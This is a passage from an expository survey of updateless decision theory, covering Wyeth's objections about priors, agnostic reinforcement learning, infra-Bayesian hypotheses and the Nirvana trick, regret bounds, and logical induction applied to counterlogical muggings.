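Wyeth turned this into a general objection in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025). He argues that a prior that captures nothing about reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs. Bayesians can usually tolerate a mistaken prior, because people with different but reasonable priors tend to agree once they have seen enough evidence. An updateless agent gives up that protection, so any fault in its prior does far more damage.

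Like Meacham, he asks which prior the agent should use. He spent a week talking to people who work on the theory and found no agreement on when the agent's hypothetical commitments should start. The most demanding answer, and perhaps the original one, is as early as possible. That may be before the agent existed, since others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to build it. At that point the agent would know nothing about the universe except what it could work out by pure reason.

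When the agent fixes its prior can determine what it does. In the coin example, an agent that permanently fixes its prior after three heads will sign after every later record, while one that waits for a fourth head will never sign. Wyeth finds it more sensible to fix the prior when the agent comes into existence, or soon afterwards, once it knows the basic facts about its universe. He argues that no real agent can think through every possible commitment at that point, so it has to work out later what it would have wanted to commit to.

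Someone who believes that every mathematically possible universe exists could defend the earliest prior. The prior's weights would then describe a real collection of worlds, and the $10 prizes would go to somebody. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe in such a collection. He also suspects that, in this universe, agents who cared about the whole collection would lose out to agents who cared only about this universe.

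In a follow-up, *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, Wyeth puts the objection from a designer's point of view. The designer already knows a good deal about the actual universe, but a newly built agent with a broad prior would sacrifice the designer's interests for benefits in universes the designer knows to be different from this one. The agent might be so capable that it could make these sacrifices and still outperform its rivals, but Wyeth would count that as a failure too, because the designer never wanted to make them. He accepts the argument from rewriting, but only for future evidence. He advises building agents that keep updating at least until they know as much as their designers. A person who wants to be updateless should start from a recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know today.

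Wyeth himself suggests a possible reply. Someone might construct a prior so cautious that nearly all commitments would look bad until the agent had become intelligent. The agent could then be updateless from the start without doing anything foolish. Wyeth would be glad to see such a prior, but he doesn't know what would make one safe, short of nearly perfect knowledge of our universe.

This reply is coherent, but it gives up much of what made updatelessness attractive. A prior that makes early commitments look bad will also make an agent refuse some good early offers, such as Omega's offer with a coin that really is fair. To refuse only the bad offers, the agent would have to distinguish a 99% probability that reflects a real stock of coins from one that doesn't. That takes knowledge of the world, which the designer would have to put into the prior or let the agent acquire by updating. Wyeth's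 alternative, an agent that forms commitments using everything it currently knows, faces a version of the same problem if it can rewrite itself on its first day.

### Looking for a good policy without a true hypothesis

Another response is to stop relying on the hypotheses and search directly for a policy that works. In agnostic policy learning, the learner tries to find a policy that earns nearly as much as the best one in a given class, which may not contain the best possible policy for the task. Exp3 did this with two policies in the repeated mugging, but Kosoy and Pathak call the situation hopeless when the class is large.

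*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where agnostic learning is easier. A supervised learner sees labelled examples and has to label new ones. For yes-or-no labels, theorists know exactly which classes of rules are learnable, and simply picking the rule with the fewest mistakes on the examples is close to optimal. A reinforcement learner also has to find the informative situations for itself and, when it chooses an action, allow for mistakes it may make later.

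Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether better access to the environment would help. They considered tasks with a fixed number of steps and four kinds of access beyond ordinary trial and error:

| Access | What the learner can do | Attempts needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model | Ask what would follow any action in any state | Exponential in the number of steps |
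| Local simulator | Return to any state it has already visited | Exponential |
| Exploratory resets | Start from states drawn from a well-spread distribution | Exponential |
| Hybrid resets | Both return to visited states and use exploratory resets | Polynomial, for one family of environments |

The hard cases resemble combination locks, in that only one sequence of actions earns the full reward. A learner that could recognise its surroundings would solve the lock fairly quickly, by trying something new whenever it returned to a familiar place. But in these environments each underlying state has an exponential number of appearances, so the learner hardly ever sees the same appearance twice and can't tell when it has gone wrong. With two possible actions at each of thirty steps, there are about a billion sequences to try.

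A generative model doesn't help, because the learner would have to guess which appearances belong to the right path. For exploratory resets, Krishnamurthy and colleagues added decoy states that the learner can't reach in normal play and in which the final reward is reversed. If the learner resets to a point after the first step and plays any fixed sequence of actions, it earns a reward half the time, whether or not the sequence is part of the right combination, so the results carry no information about the combination.

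Hybrid resets overcome the decoys by letting the learner try different policies from exactly the same point. The algorithm uses these trials to build a policy emulator, a small artificial environment in which every policy in the class earns about as much as it would in the real one. The learner then picks the policy that does best in the emulator. The number of attempts depends on the logarithm of the number of policies, so the class can be very large. The proof requires that a limited number of hidden states produce all the observations, that each observation could come from only one of them, and that the resets cover the possible next states well. Whether the method extends to more general environments is an open problem.

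None of these environments contains a predictor. They react to the learner's actions and not to its policy, so the learner faces exponential difficulty even without cross-branch dependence. Allowing predictors as well can't make the general problem easier. The positive result for hybrid resets is harder to apply here, because an agent that Omega has just asked for $100 can't go back to before the toss and see the coin land the other way. Kosoy and Pathak still use hypotheses, but each needs to describe only part of the environment, and the learner aims for a result it can guarantee however the rest behaves.

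## Can a guarantee over many environments replace a single prior?

Infra-Bayesianism is the most developed attempt to keep the advantages of an updateless agent without assuming that any of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing the theory in 2020. In it, a hypothesis can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent picks the policy with the best result it can guarantee, however the open part turns out.

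A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked why not combine ordinary Bayesian beliefs with UDT. The main answer cited the problem of realizability. UDT changes how an agent uses its prior, but the agent must still rely on that prior for every branch it trades with.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Suppose someone learns only that at most 25 are red. The chance of drawing red is then between 0 and 1/4, and the person has no grounds for favouring any value in that range. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921. One can represent it by the set of all probability distributions that give red a probability in that range.

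Such a set has to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If the chance of red could be 0 or 1/4, it could also be 1/8, the chance one gets by tossing a fair coin to choose between two such urns. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis assigns a convex set of distributions to each policy π, and the agent values the policy by the lowest expected utility in its set:

EU(π) = min Σ P(w) · U(w), where P ranges over the set for π.

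It chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest.

Omega offers a contract on a possibly biased coin. Signing costs $100 if the coin favours heads and earns $10 if it favours tails. If p is the chance that the coin favours heads, a policy of signing is worth 10 − 110p dollars on average, or $8.90 when p is 1%. An agent that knows only that p is between 0 and 5% signs, because signing guarantees an average of at least $4.50, but an agent that allows any value of p refuses, because its worst case is a $100 loss.

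Both ranges have risks. If every coin has heads on both sides, the agent that limited p to 5% signs and loses $100 each time. The agent that allowed any value avoids this loss, but if the 1% was a real frequency, it gives up $890 for every hundred coins. A guarantee holds only if its hypothesis is true, and a hypothesis vague enough to be safe may guarantee very little.

An agent that plans for the worst can still have a prior over many hypotheses and be pessimistic only within each one. Kosoy gives this answer to another objection, that planning for the worst sounds absurd because the worst case on any day is a fatal stroke within seconds. Some hypotheses put a tiny upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that they are true. A hypothesis that implies the same disaster whatever the agent does lowers every policy's score equally, so it doesn't affect the choice.

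The guarantee therefore still depends on a prior. Kosoy suggests starting from a broad prior over exact hypotheses that are too complex to use, then replacing each one with a vaguer hypothesis that is simple enough to use. Even if the true world isn't among the exact hypotheses, it may satisfy several of the vaguer ones.

### Regret measured against a guarantee

If several hypotheses can be true at once, "the best policy for the true environment" is no longer the natural standard for a learner. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use the guarantee instead. In each round the agent picks an action and nature picks any distribution of outcomes that the hypothesis allows for that action. Nature may be hostile, and may react to everything that has happened so far. Let V be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the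 hypothesis was true. The regret over T rounds is then

T · V − the agent's expected total reward,

taken in whichever permitted environment makes it largest.

Suppose a hypothesis implies that one slot machine pays at least 70 cents a play on average and another at least 50 cents. The best average it guarantees, V, is 70 cents, so an agent that averages 70 cents has no regret against it. This holds even if the second machine actually pays 90 cents, because the hypothesis doesn't guarantee that much. But if the agent also has a hypothesis that the second machine pays at least 85 cents, that hypothesis is true too, and low regret against it requires an average close to 85 cents. An agent with low regret against all its hypotheses does at least about as well as the best guarantee among the true ones.

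This modest standard was chosen partly because a more ambitious one is unattainable. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier result that, in tasks with several steps where nature has this kind of freedom, a learner's regret relative to the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps. That result does not apply when the learner is compared with a guarantee instead.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

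An agent that plans for the worst needs a way to take in evidence, and the obvious way makes it dynamically inconsistent. The following example adapts one that Kosoy and Appel use. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows it to the agent, which then says "heads" or "tails". The agent's hypothesis allows two environments, here called Copy and Reverse:

| Environment | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads |
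|---|---|---|
| Copy | $100 for saying tails, $0 for saying heads | $0 for saying tails, $100 for saying heads |
| Reverse | $50 for saying either | $100 for saying tails, $10 for saying heads |

Before the toss, a policy of always saying tails is worth $50 in Copy and $75 in Reverse, so it guarantees $50. Naming the side that landed is worth $100 in Copy but only $30 in Reverse, so it guarantees $30. The remaining two policies guarantee $30 and $0. The agent plans to say tails either way. (By randomising it could guarantee about $63, but Kosoy and Appel treat any randomising device as part of the environment, where it may be faulty or open to inspection.)

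Now the coin lands heads, and the agent conditions each environment separately on that result. Saying heads gets $100 in Copy and $10 in Reverse, so the worst case is $10. Saying tails gets $0 in Copy and $100 in Reverse, so the worst case is $0. The agent therefore says heads, which goes against its own plan.

Separate conditioning discards what each environment would have paid if the coin had landed tails. The planned answer would have earned $100 in Copy and $50 in Reverse, which contributed $50 and $25 to the original calculation. An infra-Bayesian agent carries these amounts forward and adds them to the value of each option, without dividing by the probability of heads:

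| What the agent says on heads | Copy | Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 50 + 0.5 × 100 = $100 | 25 + 0.5 × 10 = $30 | $30 |
| Tails | 50 + 0.5 × 0 = $50 | 25 + 0.5 × 100 = $75 | $50 |

It says tails, as planned.

In general, the agent stores each member of its set as a pair (m, b), where m assigns weights to histories and b is a number. The value of a pair is Σ m(w) · U(w) + b. As Aryal and colleagues describe the update, the agent sets the weight of every history ruled out by an observation to zero and adds those histories' expected utility to b. It then rescales the whole set, which doesn't affect how it ranks its options.

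The agent needs both parts of the pair. Suppose the observation has a probability of 50% under one distribution and 1% under another. The unscaled weights preserve this difference, which is strong evidence for the first distribution over the second. But if the agent kept the weights and dropped b, a $100 prize would be worth at most $1 under the second distribution. That distribution would nearly always look like the worst case, even if most of its value lay in branches that didn't occur.

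If the set contains only one distribution, b adds the same amount to every option and doesn't change their ranking, so the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. With more than one distribution, b affects which one is the worst case for each option. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore updates in a way that keeps it to the policy it preferred at the start.

One reader asked why an agent that has seen heads should listen to its past self. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, and that a learning guarantee is made from the starting point, so an algorithm designed to meet it should stay consistent with that point. This is a good reason for a designer, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the evidence has changed what matters. It also means that the update still has the problem of the coin that Omega reuses forever. If the agent's only hypothesis treats the original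 toss as fair and Omega's predictions as accurate, the agent will keep paying every week after tails.

### Making false predictions harmless

The environments described so far react to what the agent does, whereas Omega reacts to what the agent would do. To describe such a predictor using only ordinary environments, Kosoy and Appel include one environment for every policy Omega might have predicted and assume the agent faces the worst of them.

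This fails without a further step. In Newcomb's problem with a closed box, one environment has an empty box because Omega predicted that the agent would take both. An agent that takes one box gets nothing there, so the worst case favours taking both. The remedy, known as the Nirvana trick, is to give the agent unlimited reward as soon as it does something Omega did not predict:

| What the agent does | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
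|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | Unlimited reward | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Unlimited reward | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A false prediction can no longer be the worst case, so the agent evaluates each policy as if Omega had correctly predicted it, and takes one box.

With an infinite reward, the trick works only for deterministic policies, because even a tiny chance of contradicting a prediction would make the expected reward infinite. Kosoy and Appel also considered a finite version, in which the agent receives the highest ordinary reward in every later round. This version fits better with learning theory but covers fewer decision problems.

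A later formulation has no special reward. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of Brittany Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, allows the probabilities of all histories to add up to less than one. If the agent contradicts the prediction in some history, that history stops and its probability no longer counts toward the total. One can read the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction.

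The theory uses losses here instead of rewards, so a history that disappears adds nothing to the loss. In the counterfactual mugging, let the loss be 0 for winning $10,000 and 1 for giving up $100. Ending with neither has a loss of about 0.990. As before, Omega asks for money on tails and awards the prize on heads:

| Policy | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
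| Pay when asked | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The two cells where the prediction is false are missing the tails half of the probability. The agent pays because paying has the lower worst-case loss, and 0.5 is the average loss of an agent that pays an accurate Omega.

The Nirvana trick started as a hack, but Appel came to see it as a consequence of the mathematics. It appears on its own if one starts with beliefs about the whole world, including the agent, and derives from them what would happen under each policy. The newer version is still awkward because it counts a vanished history as zero loss, so adding the same constant to all the losses can change what the agent should do. Kosoy acknowledges this and suspects it is unavoidable for an agent that learns.

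### Pseudocausal problems and the transparent boxes

The method has a limit. A decision problem is pseudocausal if what the agent would do after an observation matters only when that observation has some chance of occurring. More exactly, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* requires that every suboptimal policy differ from every optimal policy after at least one observation that has nonzero probability under the suboptimal policy.

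Counterfactual mugging passes this test. Paying and refusing differ only on tails, and tails has a probability of one half under either policy.

XOR blackmail, a problem where evidential decision theory gives poor advice, also passes. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. An evidential agent pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But neither policy affects the chance of termites, so a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing costs $10,000. Someone who refuses still receives the letter 1% of the time, so the situation in which the policies differ can arise under both, and the infra-Bayesian agent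 refuses.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes fails the test if the predictor is infallible. An agent that always takes both boxes earns only $1,000. Its policy differs from one of the best policies only in what it does when it sees that the large box is full, and it never sees a full large box.

The worst-case calculation goes wrong for the same reason. Suppose the agent would leave the small box if it saw that the large one was full, and would take both otherwise, but the predictor wrongly expects it always to take both. The large box is then empty, so the agent takes both and gets $1,000. The prediction about the full box is false, but the agent never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction and no probability disappears. The agent's guarantee is therefore $1,000, the same as if it always took both. The theory ranks the two policies equally, even though the first would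 earn the agent $1 million if predicted correctly.

The problem is pseudocausal if the predictor instead leaves the large box empty exactly when the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. An agent with that policy does see the empty box, so a false prediction about that case gets tested. The infra-Bayesian agent then leaves the small box if the large one is empty and takes both if it is full. The predictor fills the large box for such an agent, so the agent collects $1,001,000.

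A little noise also repairs the original version. Suppose the predictor fills the box 1% of the time even for an agent that would take both. An agent that would leave the small box now has a 1% chance in each round of contradicting the false prediction. Over many rounds, the probability that the false prediction survives becomes small. If we count a contradicted history as paying the maximum of $1,001,000 a round, the guarantees work out as follows:

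| Rounds | Leave the small box on seeing "full" | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 a round | $11,000 a round |
| 10 | about $97,000 | $11,000 |
| 100 | about $635,000 | $11,000 |
| 1,000 | about $964,000 | $11,000 |

The two policies tie in a single round, but the better one does better as the game continues. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* states a general theorem to this effect. In any pseudocausal problem, as the weight an agent gives later rounds approaches the weight it gives earlier ones, the lowest loss it can guarantee approaches the lowest loss possible against the real predictor. A policy that is nearly optimal by the infra-Bayesian calculation is then nearly optimal in the actual problem.

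### Too updateless to learn

Kosoy leans towards the view that an agent should not be expected to succeed with the noiseless transparent boxes. To succeed, it must follow the best policy for a hypothesis even after seeing something that has zero probability under that hypothesis. But a learner has many hypotheses, and when it sees something that one of them rules out, it has to discard that hypothesis and act on the others. If it kept acting on the refuted hypothesis, it wouldn't be learning. Kosoy calls this being too updateless, though it may sound reasonable to someone looking at one problem in isolation.

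The proofs that an updateless agent would not modify itself already assume a fair environment, since an environment can reward almost any odd decision rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example was an agent that always chooses the alphabetically first option, which some problems would favour. Kosoy would make pseudocausality part of the definition of fairness. In problems that aren't pseudocausal, an agent may prefer to have a different decision rule, and she would give up self-endorsement there to keep the ability to learn.

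A critic replied that a good learner should be able to solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that this was provably impossible but had no proof, and she soon had to qualify her position.

The qualification concerns infra-Bayesian physicalism, a variant in which the agent's hypotheses describe the physical world and the computations running in it, including the agent's own. Kosoy had cited this variant in support of pseudocausality. Her spouse pointed out that she had mischaracterised it, and she agreed. In a straightforward repeated version of the noiseless transparent boxes, a physicalist agent would leave the small box.

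A physicalist agent still wouldn't always act as UDT recommends. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the opaque box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. A UDT agent takes one box, but a physicalist agent might take both, because it doesn't regard a version of itself that pressed the other button as really itself, and so treats that version's choice as unpredictable.

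In another example, the agent sees a light before pressing a button. The light is always red, but Omega fills the box if, for at least one button, the agent would take one box after seeing green and pressing that button. A UDT agent would take one box if it somehow saw green, and takes both after red. A physicalist agent that remembered seeing green might decide that all its assumptions needed revising and take both boxes. Kosoy concludes that the right standard of fairness may be weaker than pseudocausality but stronger than the one UDT assumes. So her argument about learning applies to agents whose hypotheses concern only their own actions and observations, and doesn't show that every learner must fail with the transparent boxes.

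### Does the trick only return what went in?

The same critic had a more basic complaint about the Nirvana trick. The user adds cases in which Omega is wrong, then assigns them infinite reward so that the worst-case rule ignores them. Crossing those cases out by hand would be simpler. If the solution to Newcomb's problem consists of declaring mispredictions irrelevant, the theory has contributed nothing, and the transparent boxes show that its answer only restates the user's assumptions.

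Kosoy replied that the newer formulation no longer needs the infinite reward, but she considered this a detail. She mainly argued that the critic was judging the theory by the wrong task. In her view, puzzles about predictors matter because they expose faults in existing accounts of agency, and the account she cares about is reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learners can fail in repeated games with predictors, as they do in the repeated mugging, but an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward if the game is pseudocausal.

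The critic is right about the single problem. Whoever writes the hypothesis has to state that mispredicted histories don't count, and one-boxing follows almost immediately. This doesn't explain why an agent's choice should bear on a prediction already made. But the reply is right that there is a real gain, because an agent can hold this hypothesis alongside many others without knowing which are true. If it has low regret against all of them, it must end up paying Omega in the repeated mugging.

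Kosoy also conceded that infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is a standard for algorithms to meet, not an algorithm itself. Exp3 does not exploit the structure of its hypotheses, and she expects that for an algorithm that does, the number of rounds needed will depend on the problem's complexity. How far that expectation is justified depends on which regret bounds people can prove.

### The bounds so far

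The earliest of the results is in Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). It covers bandit problems in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that restrict the average outcome of each option without fixing it completely. For example, a hypothesis might specify how total sales in two towns depend on the price a shop sets, but not how the sales divide between the towns. A hostile environment may change that split every day.

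Ignoring logarithmic factors, these are the main upper bounds on regret over T rounds or episodes:

| Result | Setting | Growth of regret | Efficient algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear hypotheses | Z² · √(WT) | Not shown |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear hypotheses | Z · √(WT) | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | Episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions | H · √(S³AT) | No |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Linear hypotheses, with options and outcomes in balls | √T, times a polynomial in the other quantities | Yes |

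Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W the dimension of the constraints. In every row, average regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows. The bounds for linear hypotheses also contain a factor that becomes very large if the equations only just meet the range of possible outcomes, like a line that barely grazes a circle. An outcome can then almost satisfy the equations while being far from any possible outcome that satisfies them exactly, so small errors in what the agent has learned can lead to high regret.

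The result for episodes comes closest to ordinary reinforcement learning. At each step, nature chooses the next state and reward from a convex set that depends on the current state and the agent's action. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent can observe them, and that the total reward is bounded. An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so the new one is better when there are many episodes. Nobody yet knows whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in this setting.

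Appel and Kosoy had to solve a problem that doesn't arise with exact hypotheses. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees at least 70 cents from a slot machine, the machine pays 80, and the agent keeps expecting 90. Its expectation agrees with the hypothesis, so testing the hypothesis won't expose the mistake. Their algorithm sets its predictions through an imaginary betting market. One bettor for each hypothesis makes money if the predictions stray from what that hypothesis allows, and an additional pessimist makes money if rewards fall short of the predictions. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can keep winning for long, which limits both kinds of error.

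Kosoy and Pathak begin with a simpler method that shows how a learner can succeed without finding out the whole truth. It keeps a region of combinations of options and average outcomes that it currently considers possible, and works in blocks of n rounds:

1. If the region contains no possible outcome for some option, choose that option. Otherwise choose the option whose worst outcome in the region is best.
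2. Play the option for the whole block and average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the region, enlarge the region to include it.

The region starts small, so the agent starts out optimistic about what nature can do. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only as the logarithm of n. If nature never uses some of its freedom, the agent never learns about that freedom and loses nothing by not knowing. With n set to about T^(2/3), the regret grows as T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that means a hundred blocks of 10,000 rounds each.

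The main algorithm improves this to √T and runs in polynomial time. Apart from logarithmic factors, no learner can do better in the worst case. The algorithm's guarantee holds only under narrow conditions. Options and outcomes must each fill a ball, rewards must be linear, and the equations must not come close to the grazing case. Several small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in those cases unless P = NP.

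Aryal and colleagues built a working infra-Bayesian agent for small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the corners of each convex set, which is enough to calculate the worst case. The agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary reinforcement learners in a test with Knightian uncertainty, and it chose the best policy in Newcomb's problem.

The efficient results are not enough for counterfactual mugging. Appel and Kosoy's framework can describe an Omega that reacts to policies, because it lets an "action" be a whole policy for an episode, but their bound for episodes assumes that nature reacts to states and actions. Treating every policy as a separate option would allow for Omega again, but it would ignore the structure Kosoy wants learners to exploit. The mugging belongs to a general class of models in which the agent sees only part of the state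 and contradictory histories vanish. When Kosoy answered the critic, nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for that class, though she thought it very likely that one exists.

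## Why is the case weaker when the uncertainty is about mathematics?

A counterlogical mugging replaces Omega's coin with a mathematical fact. In Nesov's sequel to his original puzzle, Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the usual prize to an agent willing to pay when it was even. Nesov wanted to challenge the intuition that a coin could have landed either way while a mathematical truth could not have been different.

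Part of the case for paying still holds. For an agent that hasn't computed the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it does with the coin, so the agent has the same reason to commit in advance. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI that must write a program to play the game for it. The AI can't compute the digit, but the program will be able to. Writing a program that pays is equivalent to taking a bet that wins $10,000 on one parity and loses $100 on the other, so an AI that is willing to bet on unknown digits will write one. When the program runs, though, the digit may be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4, and paying would then mean giving up $100 for the sake of a world it knows is mathematically impossible.

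The rest of the case is harder to apply to mathematics. A coin could have landed otherwise and can be tossed again, but the 10,000th digit of pi is 8 whatever happens in the world, and computing it again will always give 8. Ordinary probability theory doesn't even allow the agent to be unsure of the digit. As *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. A true mathematical statement follows from any other, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is even, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure that the digit is even as that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that gives this a 50% probability must therefore get that number from some other theory.

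### A frequency that an agent can learn

Logical induction is such a theory. Garrabrant and colleagues picture an agent's probabilities as prices on a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. On a day when the agent gives a sentence a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell its share for 50 cents. Over time, a slow theorem-prover proves or disproves more and more of the sentences.

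The traders are all the strategies that a computer can work out efficiently, meaning in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that produces such prices, though it is far too slow to use.

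The prices can become accurate before the proofs are found. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists and each case takes longer to check than the one before. A trader who noticed the pattern could buy the share for each new case whenever it was cheap, and collect $1 once the theorem-prover proved that case. To avoid exploitation, the price of the nth case on day n must approach $1 as n grows, however long the proofs take.

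The digits of pi call for a different theorem, because no efficient method seems to predict the distant ones. Take a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that an algorithm can write down quickly and that the axioms either prove or refute. A weighting gives each sentence a number wᵢ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total. If the weights are all zeros and ones, the weighting just picks out infinitely many of the sentences. An efficient procedure must produce the weights. It may consult the market's prices, provided the weights vary continuously with them. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

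(Σ wᵢ · Tᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ) → p,

where the sums run over the first n sentences and Tᵢ is 1 if φᵢ is provable and 0 if it isn't. In other words, no efficient method can pick out sentences that are true more often, or less often, than the rest. The theorem is that for any such sequence

Pₙ(φₙ) − p → 0,

where Pₙ(φₙ) is the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n.

To see why, suppose the price kept falling short of p by some fixed margin. A trader could buy a share each time. In the long run a fraction p of those shares would pay $1, so the trader would gain at least that margin per share on average, and its profits would grow without limit. It would have to space out its purchases to avoid tying up too much money in sentences the theorem-prover hasn't reached. If prices stayed too high, a trader could profit in the same way by selling shares.

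Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could compute most of these digits. If the digits are as unpredictable as they look, the inductor's price approaches 10 cents for "the nth of them is a 7" and 50 cents for "the nth of them is even".

This restores much of the empirical case. Suppose Omega plays every day with a new digit, asking for $100 if it is odd and awarding the prize if it is even. If half the digits are even, an agent that always pays averages $4,950 a round, and a logical inductor will eventually learn to give each digit the right odds before anyone can compute it. The prior then matches a frequency, as it did with a fresh coin.

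However, the theorem puts no limit on how long the prices take to settle, and it concerns only what the agent believes. Once the theorem-prover reaches a digit, the inductor's price for it goes to 0 or 1, so an agent that decides by current prices will refuse to pay for an odd digit. An updateless agent has to use the price from before the calculation. When there are many digits, it has a good reason to do so, because the even ones win it prizes on other days.

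### One digit, used again and again

Now suppose Omega returns every week and always uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5. The sentences "the digit is even in week 1", "the digit is even in week 2" and so on are all false, so their frequency of truth is zero, and the inductor learns to assign them that probability. An agent could not learn from this sequence to assign a probability of one half to the digit being even.

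A designer can defend having agents pay even when Omega reuses each agent's coin flip forever, because about half of the agents will win. But if a thousand agents all play with the 10,001st digit of pi, they give up $100,000 a week between them and nobody wins a prize. This would be true even if every mathematically possible universe existed, because the digit is 5 in all of them. The designer would have to give the agents different digits to recover an average of $4,950.

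*Logical Induction* contains a case that falls between the two games. The first sentence in a sequence is true if a certain distant digit of pi is even. The next ten sentences all depend on a second digit, the hundred after that on a third, and so on, with each cluster ten times as long as the last. Each cluster makes up slightly more than 90% of the sentences up to its end, so the share of true sentences at that point is either above 90% or below 10%, and it keeps swinging between the two instead of settling at one half. A stronger version of the theorem covers this sequence by testing only sentences spaced far enough apart for the theorem-prover to settle each one before the next. The inductor gives every sentence a probability of about one half when it comes up, even though that number looks badly wrong for millions of sentences at a time. The theorem works because the sequence keeps introducing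 new digits, which doesn't happen when everything depends on a single digit.

The 10,001st digit could be grouped with the other digits, half of which are even, and Nesov suggested treating its position as the random quantity. If Omega picks the position by rolling dice, or asks the agent for a number before explaining the game, half the positions it might have used hold even digits, and the case for paying is as good as it was for the coin. But the uncertainty is then about which position Omega used, which is an ordinary fact about the world. If Omega searched the digits for an odd one, it doesn't matter that half of the others are even.

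*the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* shows how much can depend on this choice of comparison. Omega computes the first digit of 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), a number with nearly 20,000 digits that begins with a 2. If the first digit is even, Omega asks for $10. If it is odd, Omega pays $9 to an agent that would have handed over the $10. Whether the digit is even or odd is certain within each world, so neither world supplies a weight for the other. The agent has to imagine that it doesn't know the digit and ask what probability it would then give to the digit being even.

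The essay uses Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many collections of numbers and gives the digit d a probability of log₁₀(1 + 1/d). An even first digit then has a probability of 39.11%, so paying is worth

0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10 ≈ $1.57.

With equal weights it would be worth −$0.50. A commenter pointed out that Omega might have used a digit of pi instead, which would make the weights more equal. If the agent thinks the use of pi is more than about 76% likely, it should refuse. The mathematics of the tower can't settle this, because it gives a first digit of 2 a probability of 100%.

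### Handing control to a better mathematician

Garrabrant has argued that empirical updatelessness is easy and logical updatelessness is hard. In the usual models, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observing the world, so it never becomes more capable. It can write a table that gives an action for every possible observation, and understand every entry, as the agent in the urn problem did. Its later selves then only need to look up what to do.

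A real agent gets better at mathematics over time, so its later selves will prove things that its earlier self couldn't have followed. The earlier self can't store a table covering every result of every calculation, so it can only choose a program to run. That program will reason in ways the early agent can't check, which means the early agent is giving control to something more capable that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant therefore groups logical updatelessness with the problem of how a person could direct a more powerful machine.

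A single set of aims must govern the agent throughout if its later self is never to want to overrule its earlier one. These aims must be simple enough for the early agent to act on, and the later agent must use all its extra ability to pursue them. The most informative proof that an updateless agent wouldn't rewrite itself assumes that the agent can judge the value of a later choice without knowing what that choice will be. That is a strong assumption for an agent that has barely begun to learn mathematics.

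The early agent also has to know enough to choose sensibly. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, for example, a logical inductor that has run for only a short time picks the policy. It has to stop before it learns the digit, but if it stops too soon its beliefs may be nearly worthless. Demski asks how many primality tests an agent should run on a large number before deciding how to respond to a mugging that depends on whether the number is prime.

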